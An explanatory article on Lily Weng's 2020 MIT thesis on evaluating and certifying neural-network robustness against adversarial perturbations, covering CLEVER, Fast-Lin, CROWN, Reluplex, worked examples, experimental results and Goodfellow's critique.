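# Lily Weng's MIT thesis on measuring and certifying the robustness of neural networks

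## What the thesis set out to measure

*Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (September 2020, 143 pages) is Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng's doctoral thesis from the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Luca Daniel was the thesis advisor. The thesis is about the robustness of neural-network classifiers, which is how far someone can change an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, before the network assigns it to a different class.

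Weng names five methods in the abstract. CLEVER is a robustness score. Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert are certification algorithms, which prove that no input change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. PROVEN gives guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Weng tested the methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The abstract covers both adversarial changes to inputs, which someone searches for to make the network fail, and non-adversarial changes, which arise by accident. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, list data rounding, input preprocessing and background noise as accidental sources.

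Each method first appeared in a co-authored paper, and this account draws on those papers and the abstract. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. Weng and Huan Zhang, who was then at the University of California, Davis, contributed equally to all three, and Zhang is listed first on the CROWN paper. Akhilan Boopathy is the first author of *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and Weng is the second. Daniel is the last author of all five papers.

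### The distance to the nearest mistake

The problem goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that trained image classifiers could fail after pixel changes so slight that a viewer would hardly notice them. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to the original image.

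Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the smallest change to an image that leads the network to a chosen wrong class and leaves the image valid. The minimum distortion for a given input is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The same network can have a large minimum distortion for one photograph and a tiny one for another.

Which change is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it, and the papers use three. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows every pixel to shift by up to 0.1 at once. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original in the chosen norm.

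A classifier computes one output for each class and predicts the class with the largest output. The margin g(x) is the originally predicted class's output minus another class's output, and the prediction changes when g(x) falls below zero. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the minimum distortion is the shortest distance from the original input at which any of them reaches zero.

The minimum distortion is hard to compute because of the network's activation functions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function, most commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single linear formula, and the minimum distortion would be the margin divided by a norm of that formula's weights.

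### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a made-up network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The predicted class has the output 2.1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the rival has the output ReLU(x1 − x2), and the margin is

g(x) = 2.1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The original input is (0, 0), where both ReLUs are zero and the margin is 2.1. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball. The first ReLU is never negative, so it cannot lower the margin. The second can lower it by at most 2ε, because x1 − x2 is largest when x1 rises by ε and x2 falls by ε. So g(x) ≥ 2.1 − 2ε everywhere in the ball. The point (ε, −ε) attains this bound, because x1 + x2 − 1 equals −1 there, which makes the first ReLU zero, and the second equals 2ε. The margin at this point reaches zero when ε = 1.05, and beyond that the rival class scores higher, so the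 minimum distortion in ℓ∞ is 1.05.

The nearest tie is at (1.05, −1.05). Its distance from the origin, which is also the minimum distortion, is about 1.485 in ℓ2 and 2.1 in ℓ1, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated.

### What an attack can establish

An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at a certain distance, the minimum distortion is at most that distance. Successful attacks therefore give "just upper bounds" on the minimum distortion, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) pointed out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

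In the small network, such a bound can be far off. An attack that only lowers x2 reduces the margin of 2.1 by the size of the change, so it succeeds at distance 2.1, twice the true value. An attack that only raises x1 reduces the margin to 1.1 when x1 reaches 1, and the margin stays there because from that point the first ReLU grows as fast as the second. This attack fails at every distance, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that the network was perfectly robust.

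Real attacks search far more cleverly than this, but real defences have failed because of the same gap. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues noted that other researchers had broken many published defences with more advanced attacks. Adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and retrain the network on them with the correct labels, can also leave a network open to attacks not used in training. Boopathy and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "game-based". The defender chooses which attacks to test against, and the result may not hold for others.

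### Exact verification and its cost

A ReLU network is linear once one knows which neurons are on and which are off. That suggests a way to find the minimum distortion exactly, by treating every combination as a separate linear problem. The small network has four:

- With both neurons off, the margin is 2.1.
- With only the first on, it is at least 2.1.
- With only the second on, it is 2.1 − (x1 − x2), which can fall to 2.1 − 2ε.
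- With both on, it is 1.1 + 2·x2, and since x1 + x2 must then be at least 1, it cannot fall below 3.1 − 2ε.

The third case fails first, at 1.05. A set of n neurons can produce up to 2^n combinations, so 300 neurons can produce up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be negative or positive within the perturbation ball, have to be split into two cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid most of the splitting. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and lets their values break the ReLU rule temporarily during the search. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. The search ends with either an adversarial example or a proof that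 the ball contains none. Often, only about a tenth of the neurons had to be split, because the bounds derived along the way determined which case applied to the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons. On the hardest of five test inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Each run gives a yes-or-no result for a single radius, so narrowing down the minimum distortion takes a series of runs. For another input, the results placed the minimum between 0.025 and 0.05. Reluplex is exact in principle, but the researchers used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding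 error did not guarantee correct answers.

An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and Weng and colleagues considered Reluplex infeasible even for a small MNIST classifier. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition.

There is a theoretical reason verification takes so much computation. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in one specified region whose output lies in another. One can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known algorithm always finds a solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The argument translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. In 3-SAT one must set true-or-false variables so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term.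 If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when a clause has a true term and 0 when it has none. The sum of these values over all the clauses can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had assumed that a proposed input could be checked quickly, without showing that its numbers could be written compactly, and their translation of real numbers into true and false was faulty. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts, so the result stands. Their version guesses which linear piece each neuron is on, then uses linear programming to check whether a suitable input exists, much as in the four cases above. They also proved that the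 problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

Approximating the minimum distortion with a known error is also hard, at least in the ℓ1 norm. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. Any fast method that proves lower bounds must therefore be loose on some networks, and how loose it is on the networks people actually train has to be measured experimentally.

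### Lower bounds, proved and estimated

A certified lower bound is a distance proven to be no greater than the minimum distortion. No attack can succeed within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The bound doesn't establish whether an attack can succeed beyond it. For example, a certified bound of 0.5 is no evidence of an adversarial example at 0.6. For this reason, Zhang (2021) describes CROWN as "incomplete" verification in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Zero is always a valid lower bound but isn't useful, so the aim is to compute a bound close to the true value in a reasonable time.

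Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested a certified bound that takes little computation. Their method finds the most that each layer can magnify a change, then multiplies these factors together. In the small network, moving each input by ε can move x1 + x2 by 2ε and x1 − x2 by 2ε. The margin subtracts one ReLU from the other, so the calculation allows it to fall by 4ε. Dividing the margin of 2.1 by 4 gives a certified bound of 0.525, half the true value. The bound is too low because the method treats the layers separately. x1 + x2 moves by 2ε only if the inputs move in the same direction, and x1 − x2 only if they move in opposite directions, so no single change can do both. Each further layer can loosen the bound in the same way, and Weng and colleagues found that the bounds for deep networks were close to zero.

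Hein and Andriushchenko did better by using the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change inside a ball around the input. The answer cannot change within a distance equal to the margin divided by that constant, or within the ball's radius if that is smaller, since the rate holds only inside the ball. For a linear classifier the bound is exact. In their experiments the local constants were up to eight times smaller than those from the layer-by-layer approach, and a smaller constant gives a larger guarantee. But they worked out the bound for neural networks with only one hidden layer, because in deeper ones the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately. They also required a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

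This was roughly the state of the field when Weng and Zhang began to publish. CLEVER extends the local approach to deep ReLU networks by estimating the constant from samples. It gives an estimated lower bound, which is meant to lie below the minimum distortion but is not proven to. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimate "without certificates". Fast-Lin and CROWN compute proven lower bounds. On the small network, the certified bound of 0.525 is pessimistic but valid. An estimate of 1.2 would be closer to the minimum distortion but above it, so it would not be a valid lower bound, and without the exact solution no one could tell this from the number alone.

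## CLEVER, a robustness score estimated by sampling

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates how far an input can move before the margin might reach zero. Weng and colleagues designed it to work without running any attack and to handle networks large enough for ImageNet.

### The bound

Suppose the margin g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then a change δ to the original input x0 leaves a margin of at least

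g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − L·‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays above zero while ‖δ‖ is less than g(x0)/L, so no change smaller than g(x0)/L can make the network predict this rival class. Each rival has its own margin and L, and the smallest ratio of margin to L is the bound for the input.

L is the largest norm of the margin's gradient (its rate of change in each coordinate). The norm used to measure the gradient depends on the norm used to limit the change to the input. If every coordinate can move by up to ε, the worst change moves each one in the direction that lowers the margin, and the effects add up. An ℓ∞ limit on the change therefore requires the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In general, an ℓp limit requires the dual norm, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

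In the small network of the previous section, the gradient is (0, 0) where both ReLUs are off, (1, 1) where only the first is on, (−1, 1) where only the second is on, and (0, 2) where both are on. The largest ℓ1 norm is 2, so the ℓ∞ bound is 2.1/2 = 1.05, which equals the minimum distortion. In ℓ2, the largest gradient norm over a wide ball is also 2, where both ReLUs are on, so the bound is again 1.05, but the minimum distortion is 1.485. The bound can therefore be loose even when L is exact, because the steepest region determines L even if it isn't on the way to the nearest tie.

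Like Hein and Andriushchenko, Weng and colleagues used the local Lipschitz constant, so L is the maximum over a ball of radius R and the bound cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this limit but can also increase L by including steeper regions.

A ReLU has a kink at zero, where the gradient does not exist. To cover ReLU networks, Weng and colleagues used one-sided directional derivatives, which give the rate of change from a point in a given direction. A straight line between two inputs crosses only a finite number of kinks, so they could apply the argument to each stretch between kinks and add up the results.

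### Estimating L from samples

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives the gradient at any single point quickly. Finding the maximum over a ball is much harder, since an ImageNet input in these experiments has 150,528 coordinates. For one rival class, CLEVER works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R, compute the dual norm of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
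2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, meaning with the parameters that make the observed values most probable.
4. Use the distribution's right end-point, the highest value it allows, as L.
5. Report the smaller of g(x0)/L and R.

An untargeted score, which covers a change to any other class, is the lowest result from running the procedure for each of those classes. Weng and colleagues set R to 5 throughout.

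The largest gradient in a sample can fall short of the true maximum by an unknown amount, and the fitted distribution is meant to make up the difference. The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maxima of ever larger samples settle into a distribution that isn't a single point, it belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit, and the gradient norms must have one because L is finite. Its cumulative distribution function is

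G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where a is the end-point, b the scale and c the shape.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and a proposed one. Depending on the network, norm and target, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull for 93% to 100% of images. They concluded that the fitted end-point was a good estimate of L, but the test can't establish this because the end-point lies beyond the observed maxima, and curves that agree on those maxima can have different end-points. Fitting and testing on the same maxima also makes the test easier to pass. A good fit also can't rule out a steep region that the samples missed. If such a region fills a billionth of the ball, the chance that any of the 512,000 points lands in it is about 1 in 2,000.

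The theory also has a gap for ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only a finite number of values. When a distribution has a finite number of values, the maxima of large samples nearly all equal the highest one, and the theorem's condition fails. In the small network, the ℓ1 norm is always 0 or 2. About 70% of the ball of radius 5 gives 2, so practically every batch has a maximum of 2 and there is no curve to fit. A large network may have so many values that the sampled maxima still look continuous, which would explain the good fits, but the support for the reverse Weibull would then be empirical.

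End-points are difficult to estimate in other applications too. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies extreme value theory to the errors of neural networks, which typically have a finite upper limit. Classical estimators often gave results inconsistent with that limit, so the paper derives a new one. CLEVER avoids this failure by fitting only the reverse Weibull, which always has a finite end-point, but its estimate of that end-point can still be inaccurate.

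On one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for the ImageNet classifier MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, which are also ImageNet classifiers. At those rates, 500 batches take 24 to 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

### Tests against attacks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks on 11 networks. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change that produces the target class. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) takes repeated steps according to the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the distances they found are upper bounds on the minimum distortion.

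For both MNIST and CIFAR, the researchers tested a network with one hidden layer (MLP), a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN), and two defended versions of the CNN. One used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced, and the other used bounded ReLU, which caps each neuron's output. The target class was the least likely class, a random class or the runner-up. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for the least likely class.

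| Network | CW attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 2.575 | 1.409 |
| MNIST, CNN | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, distillation | 2.644 | 1.532 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR, MLP | 1.123 | 0.620 |
| CIFAR, CNN | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR, distillation | 2.065 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR, bounded ReLU | 0.407 | 0.140 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 |
| MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 |

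On ten of the networks, the average score is below the average attack distance, as it should be for a lower bound. The gap is small for Inception-v3 but more than fivefold for the CIFAR CNN. A large gap could mean that a better attack exists or that the score is too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from these numbers. The gaps are generally wider in ℓ∞. For ResNet-50 with the same target type, the average score is 0.002 and the average I-FGSM distance is 0.015.

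The exception is the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, whose average score was 3.312 even though the CW attack had succeeded at an average distance of 2.349. On at least some images, then, the score was not a lower bound. The score was also misleading about the defence, because bounded ReLU raised it from 1.257 to 3.312 while the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. On CIFAR, bounded ReLU lowered both the score and the attack distance, and Weng and colleagues judged it ineffective there.

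The average score was also too high for both MLPs when the target was the runner-up class, at 1.383 against 1.128 on MNIST and 0.599 against 0.262 on CIFAR. Attacks on the CIFAR MLP needed about a quarter of the distance they needed for the least likely class, but the score hardly changed.

Averages can also hide errors on individual images. For Inception-v3 with least-likely targets, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distance of a successful CW attack on 25% of images, compared with 4% for both ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. Still, these percentages are minimum error rates, because a better attack could show that more scores are too high.

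### Comparison with exact values

An attack can show that a score is too high, but it can't measure the error in L. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, computed L exactly for small networks by mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time. On a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low, which makes the ratio g(x0)/L about 59% too high. Taking the largest gradient norm from a random selection of points gave an L that was 42% too low, so the extreme value fit reduced the error only slightly. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate of L was 28% too high, which makes the ratio too low, the safer error.

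Jordan and Dimakis also proved that L is hard to approximate in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. If 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the previous section, takes exponential time to solve, then no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. CLEVER is randomised and offers no such guarantee.

### Goodfellow's objection

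Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. It had already misled researchers who tested defences with attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that it similarly makes CLEVER overestimate a network's robustness.

The counterexample uses a staircase function to round the inputs before they enter the network. Suppose it rounds the small network's x1 and x2 to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. The estimated L is then zero, g(x0)/L is infinite, and the score rises to the cap of 5. But the minimum distortion is still 1.05. For example, the input (1.06, −1.06) rounds to (1.1, −1.1), where the margin is 2.1 − 2.2 = −0.1 and the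 rival wins.

A staircase has jumps, so no finite L exists and CLEVER's theorem does not apply. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. If the ramps in the small network are a billionth of a unit wide, L is finite but very large, and the correct bound is about 0.00000001. The chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands on a ramp with a nonzero gradient is below 1%, so CLEVER would almost certainly still return 5.

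Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also argued that the theory's conditions never strictly hold on a computer, because computers store numbers with finite precision and any function that isn't constant therefore changes in small jumps. Sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, can also become so flat that the computer rounds their gradient to zero, and the CLEVER score doesn't show when this has happened.

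### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for people who have full access to the network. It computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation instead of comparing outputs at neighbouring points, so small rounding jumps don't make the gradient zero. It uses the logits, the class outputs before the network converts them into probabilities, which avoids the flattening that this conversion can cause. Because CLEVER samples a whole region, it is also likely to include points outside any small area of masked gradients.

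For layers such as the staircase, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which other researchers had developed to attack masked networks. The network still processes the rounded input, but the gradient is calculated as if rounding had left the input unchanged. In the small network, this restores gradients with a norm of 2 and gives a score of 1.05.

Weng and colleagues tested BPDA on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For random targets, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG. Neither transformation raised the score, and the researchers concluded that neither added real robustness.

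The reply answers the finite-precision argument and handles rounding layers that the user knows about. BPDA works only if the user identifies the layer responsible and the layer's output stays close to its input. With narrow ramps, automatic differentiation runs without an error and returns zero almost everywhere, so a user who overlooks the layer gets a high score and no warning. Using logits also doesn't prevent flattening inside the network. Such flattening may explain the bounded ReLU result on MNIST, since a bounded ReLU is flat above its limit as well as below zero. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

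Masking can also arise from training, without an unusual layer that could be replaced. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) examined a CIFAR network trained against a single-step attack. The network's accuracy was 77% against that kind of attack but 0% against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. Its gradients were unusually large but pointed in directions unhelpful to an attacker. This type of masking may affect CLEVER less, because CLEVER uses only the size of gradients, but Gomes did not test it.

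None of these remedies turns the estimate into a certificate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites Goodfellow and describes CLEVER as having "a soundness problem", because it only approximates the lower bound statistically.

### Second-order CLEVER

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduced a second version of the score. The original bound assumes that the margin could fall at the steepest rate found anywhere in the ball. Second-order CLEVER starts from the gradient at the input itself and limits how quickly that gradient can change:

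g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

Here b is the gradient norm at x0, and a is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, within the ball. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the distance (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x0)))/a, again capped at R. The algorithm estimates a from samples, using extreme value theory, so the result is still not a certificate. The bound requires an activation function with second derivatives, such as tanh, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

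On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR, the second-order score was the higher of the two on 82% of images for runner-up targets but on only 24% for random targets. Both versions' average scores were below the CW distance. Weng and colleagues treated a higher score as an improvement, but a higher estimate of a bound can also be an overestimate.

### Later use

CLEVER became a standard metric despite these problems. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library for testing models, which includes targeted and untargeted versions of CLEVER. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, presents CLEVER as the extreme-value approach to estimating L.

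Recent papers do not always use the name CLEVER in its original sense. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CLEVER as a baseline for its own metric but reports the gradient norm as the score, so lower values mean greater robustness. On CIFAR, these values ranked four architectures in the same order as a separate estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Ranking by CW attack success gave the same order, except that ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16 were swapped. CLEVER was the fastest of the methods timed. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVER among "certified robustness metrics", although it does not certify robustness.

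## Fast-Lin and CROWN, lower bounds that are proved

Fast-Lin and CROWN replace CLEVER's random samples with inequalities that hold at every point of the perturbation ball, so the distances they return are certified lower bounds. Fast-Lin came first and handles only ReLU networks, and CROWN generalises it to other activation functions.

### The shared procedure

For a given radius ε, both algorithms try to prove that the margin stays above zero throughout the ball. In a ReLU network they proceed as follows:

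1. Find the lowest value l and the highest value u that each neuron's input can take inside the ball.
2. Sort the neurons. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most 0, the output is always zero. Any other neuron is unstable, and two straight lines replace its ReLU, one above it and one below it between l and u. This is the linear relaxation.
3. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Substitute the lower line where a neuron's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result can never exceed the true margin. Repeat this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.
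4. Minimise the resulting expression, c + a·x. Its lowest value in the ball is c + a·x0 − ε‖a‖, measured in the dual norm, so no optimisation software is needed.
5. If the minimum is above zero, the radius is certified. Use binary search to find the largest ε that passes.

The first layer's inputs are linear in x, so l and u are easy to find there. For a deeper neuron, the algorithms run steps 2 to 4 on the neuron's input, as if it were the output of a shorter network. With m layers of n neurons each, computing time grows in proportion to m²n³.

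Both algorithms use the same upper line, from (l, 0) to (u, u), with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin. Fast-Lin gives it the same slope as the upper line, so one set of coefficients yields both the upper and the lower limit of a neuron, which saves time. CROWN sets the lower slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU.

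CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan, whose graphs curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If all of a neuron's possible inputs are positive, the line joining the two end-points of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. If they are all negative, the joining line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end-point and touches the curve at a positive input, while the lower line starts at the right end-point and touches the curve at a negative input. CROWN finds both points of contact by binary search.

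Alongside Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lip, which computes a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant and divides the margin by it. Fast-Lip performed better than Fast-Lin on two-layer networks in the ℓ1 norm but much worse on deeper ones.

### Working through the small network

In the small network from the first section, the margin is

g(x) = 2.1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

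and the minimum distortion in ℓ∞ is 1.05. The second ReLU has an input between −2ε and 2ε and a weight of −1, so both algorithms use its upper line, ½(x1 − x2) + ε. The first ReLU has an input between −1 − 2ε and −1 + 2ε and becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.5. Its weight is +1, so it needs a lower line.

Fast-Lin gives that line the slope s = (2ε − 1)/(4ε), and therefore

g(x) ≥ 2.1 + s(x1 + x2 − 1) − ½(x1 − x2) − ε.

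The minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is 2.1 − 2ε − s, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.934. The s is subtracted because the lower line dips below zero for negative inputs, although the ReLU never does. CROWN sets the line's slope to 0 because |l| is larger than u. This removes the s term, so the minimum is 2.1 − 2ε and CROWN certifies the exact value of 1.05. The layer-by-layer method of Szegedy and colleagues certified only 0.525.

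CROWN is not always the tighter of the two. Consider a different margin,

g(x) = 1.6 + ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

with ε = 1. The true minimum over the ball is 0.6, so no change of this size can alter the answer. The first ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3. If its lower line has slope a, the procedure gives a minimum of 0.1 − |a − 0.5|. Fast-Lin uses a = 0.75 and gets −0.15. CROWN uses a = 1 and gets −0.4. Both fail to certify a ball that is in fact safe. A slope of 0.5 gives +0.1 and succeeds, because x1 then cancels out of the expression.

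CROWN's rule chooses a slope based on the area under one neuron's graph, but the best slope also depends on how that neuron combines with the others. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so α-CROWN can use gradients to adjust all the slopes and raise the final bound, and the result is a certificate whenever it stops. Zhang describes how α-CROWN can improve the hidden neurons' limits l and u at the same time.

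### The 2018 experiments

The table gives average ℓ∞ distances for 100 test images with random target classes. The label 7 × [1024] stands for seven layers with 1,024 neurons each.

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CLEVER | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × [1024] | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, 3 × [1024] | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 |
| MNIST, 4 × [1024] | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 0.0793 | 0.1303 |
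| CIFAR, 5 × [2048] | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR, 6 × [2048] | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR, 7 × [1024] | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0112 | 0.0218 |

CROWN's lower bounds are 9% larger than Fast-Lin's on the shallowest network and about 26% larger on the CIFAR networks, and Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took less than twice as long. Both methods' bounds are far below the distances at which attacks succeed. On the seven-layer CIFAR network, the attack distance is about 13 times CROWN's bound. On MNIST, this ratio rises from about 4 with two layers to 13 with four, because each layer's relaxation adds to the error of the layers before it.

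The minimum distortion lies in that gap. CLEVER's averages are also in the gap and much closer to the attack results, but they are only estimates.

Reluplex can compute exact values for small networks, which show how much of the gap between the attack and Fast-Lin comes from each. On the MNIST network 2 × [20], the exact average was 0.07765, compared with 0.0806 for the attack, 0.0428 for CLEVER and 0.0309 for Fast-Lin. The attack was therefore within 4% of the exact value, and the looseness of Fast-Lin's bound accounted for nearly all of the gap. On 3 × [20], the exact average was 0.06824, compared with 0.0811 for the attack and 0.0229 for Fast-Lin. The same may hold for the larger networks, but nobody had exact values for them.

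On the 3 × [20] network, Fast-Lin took an average of 6 milliseconds per image, while Reluplex, the exact method, took 11.6 hours, nearly seven million times as long. Weng and colleagues also compared their algorithms with linear programming, which finds the best bound that a given relaxation allows. Their bounds were within 35% of the linear-programming results, usually within about 10%, and were 33 to 14,000 times faster to compute. On 2 × [1024], for example, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds and linear programming took 21 seconds, and Fast-Lin's bound was 9% lower. Fast-Lin took about 10 seconds on the seven-layer CIFAR network, using a single processor core.

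Researchers can also use certificates to test whether a defence works. Weng and colleagues applied Fast-Lin to MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. For random targets, the average certificate rose from 0.022 to 0.173 on the three-layer network and from 0.008 to 0.112 on the four-layer one. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. Defensive distillation raised the same certificates to only 0.038 and 0.020.

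Training can increase a network's certificate by making the network easier to certify, without making it more robust. But the three-layer network's average certificate of 0.173 is above 0.148, the average distortion at which attacks succeeded on the undefended version. If the test images are comparable, the average minimum distortion must have increased. The four-layer network's average certificate of 0.112 is below the undefended attack average of 0.130, so it doesn't prove an increase.

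Networks with other activation functions took about 20% longer to certify. On the six-layer CIFAR networks, the average certificate was 0.00055 for both tanh and arctan, about half the ReLU figure. The networks were trained separately, so the difference could reflect either their actual robustness or looser relaxations.

### Two limits on fast bounds

Complexity theory sets one limit. By the theorem from the first section, no fast algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 bound within a factor of about ln n of the minimum distortion unless P = NP. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. In the simplest version, each input of the network stands for a set and is 1 if that set is chosen. Each hidden neuron stands for an element, and the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − Σu), where Σu counts the chosen sets that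 contain the element, equals 1 when the element is covered. The output becomes positive only when all elements are covered. The original input is all zeros, so the ℓ1 size of a change is the number of chosen sets, and the minimum distortion is the size of the smallest cover. Other researchers had already proved that set cover is hard to approximate within that factor.

The theorem doesn't cover ℓ∞, so it can't explain the gaps in the table.

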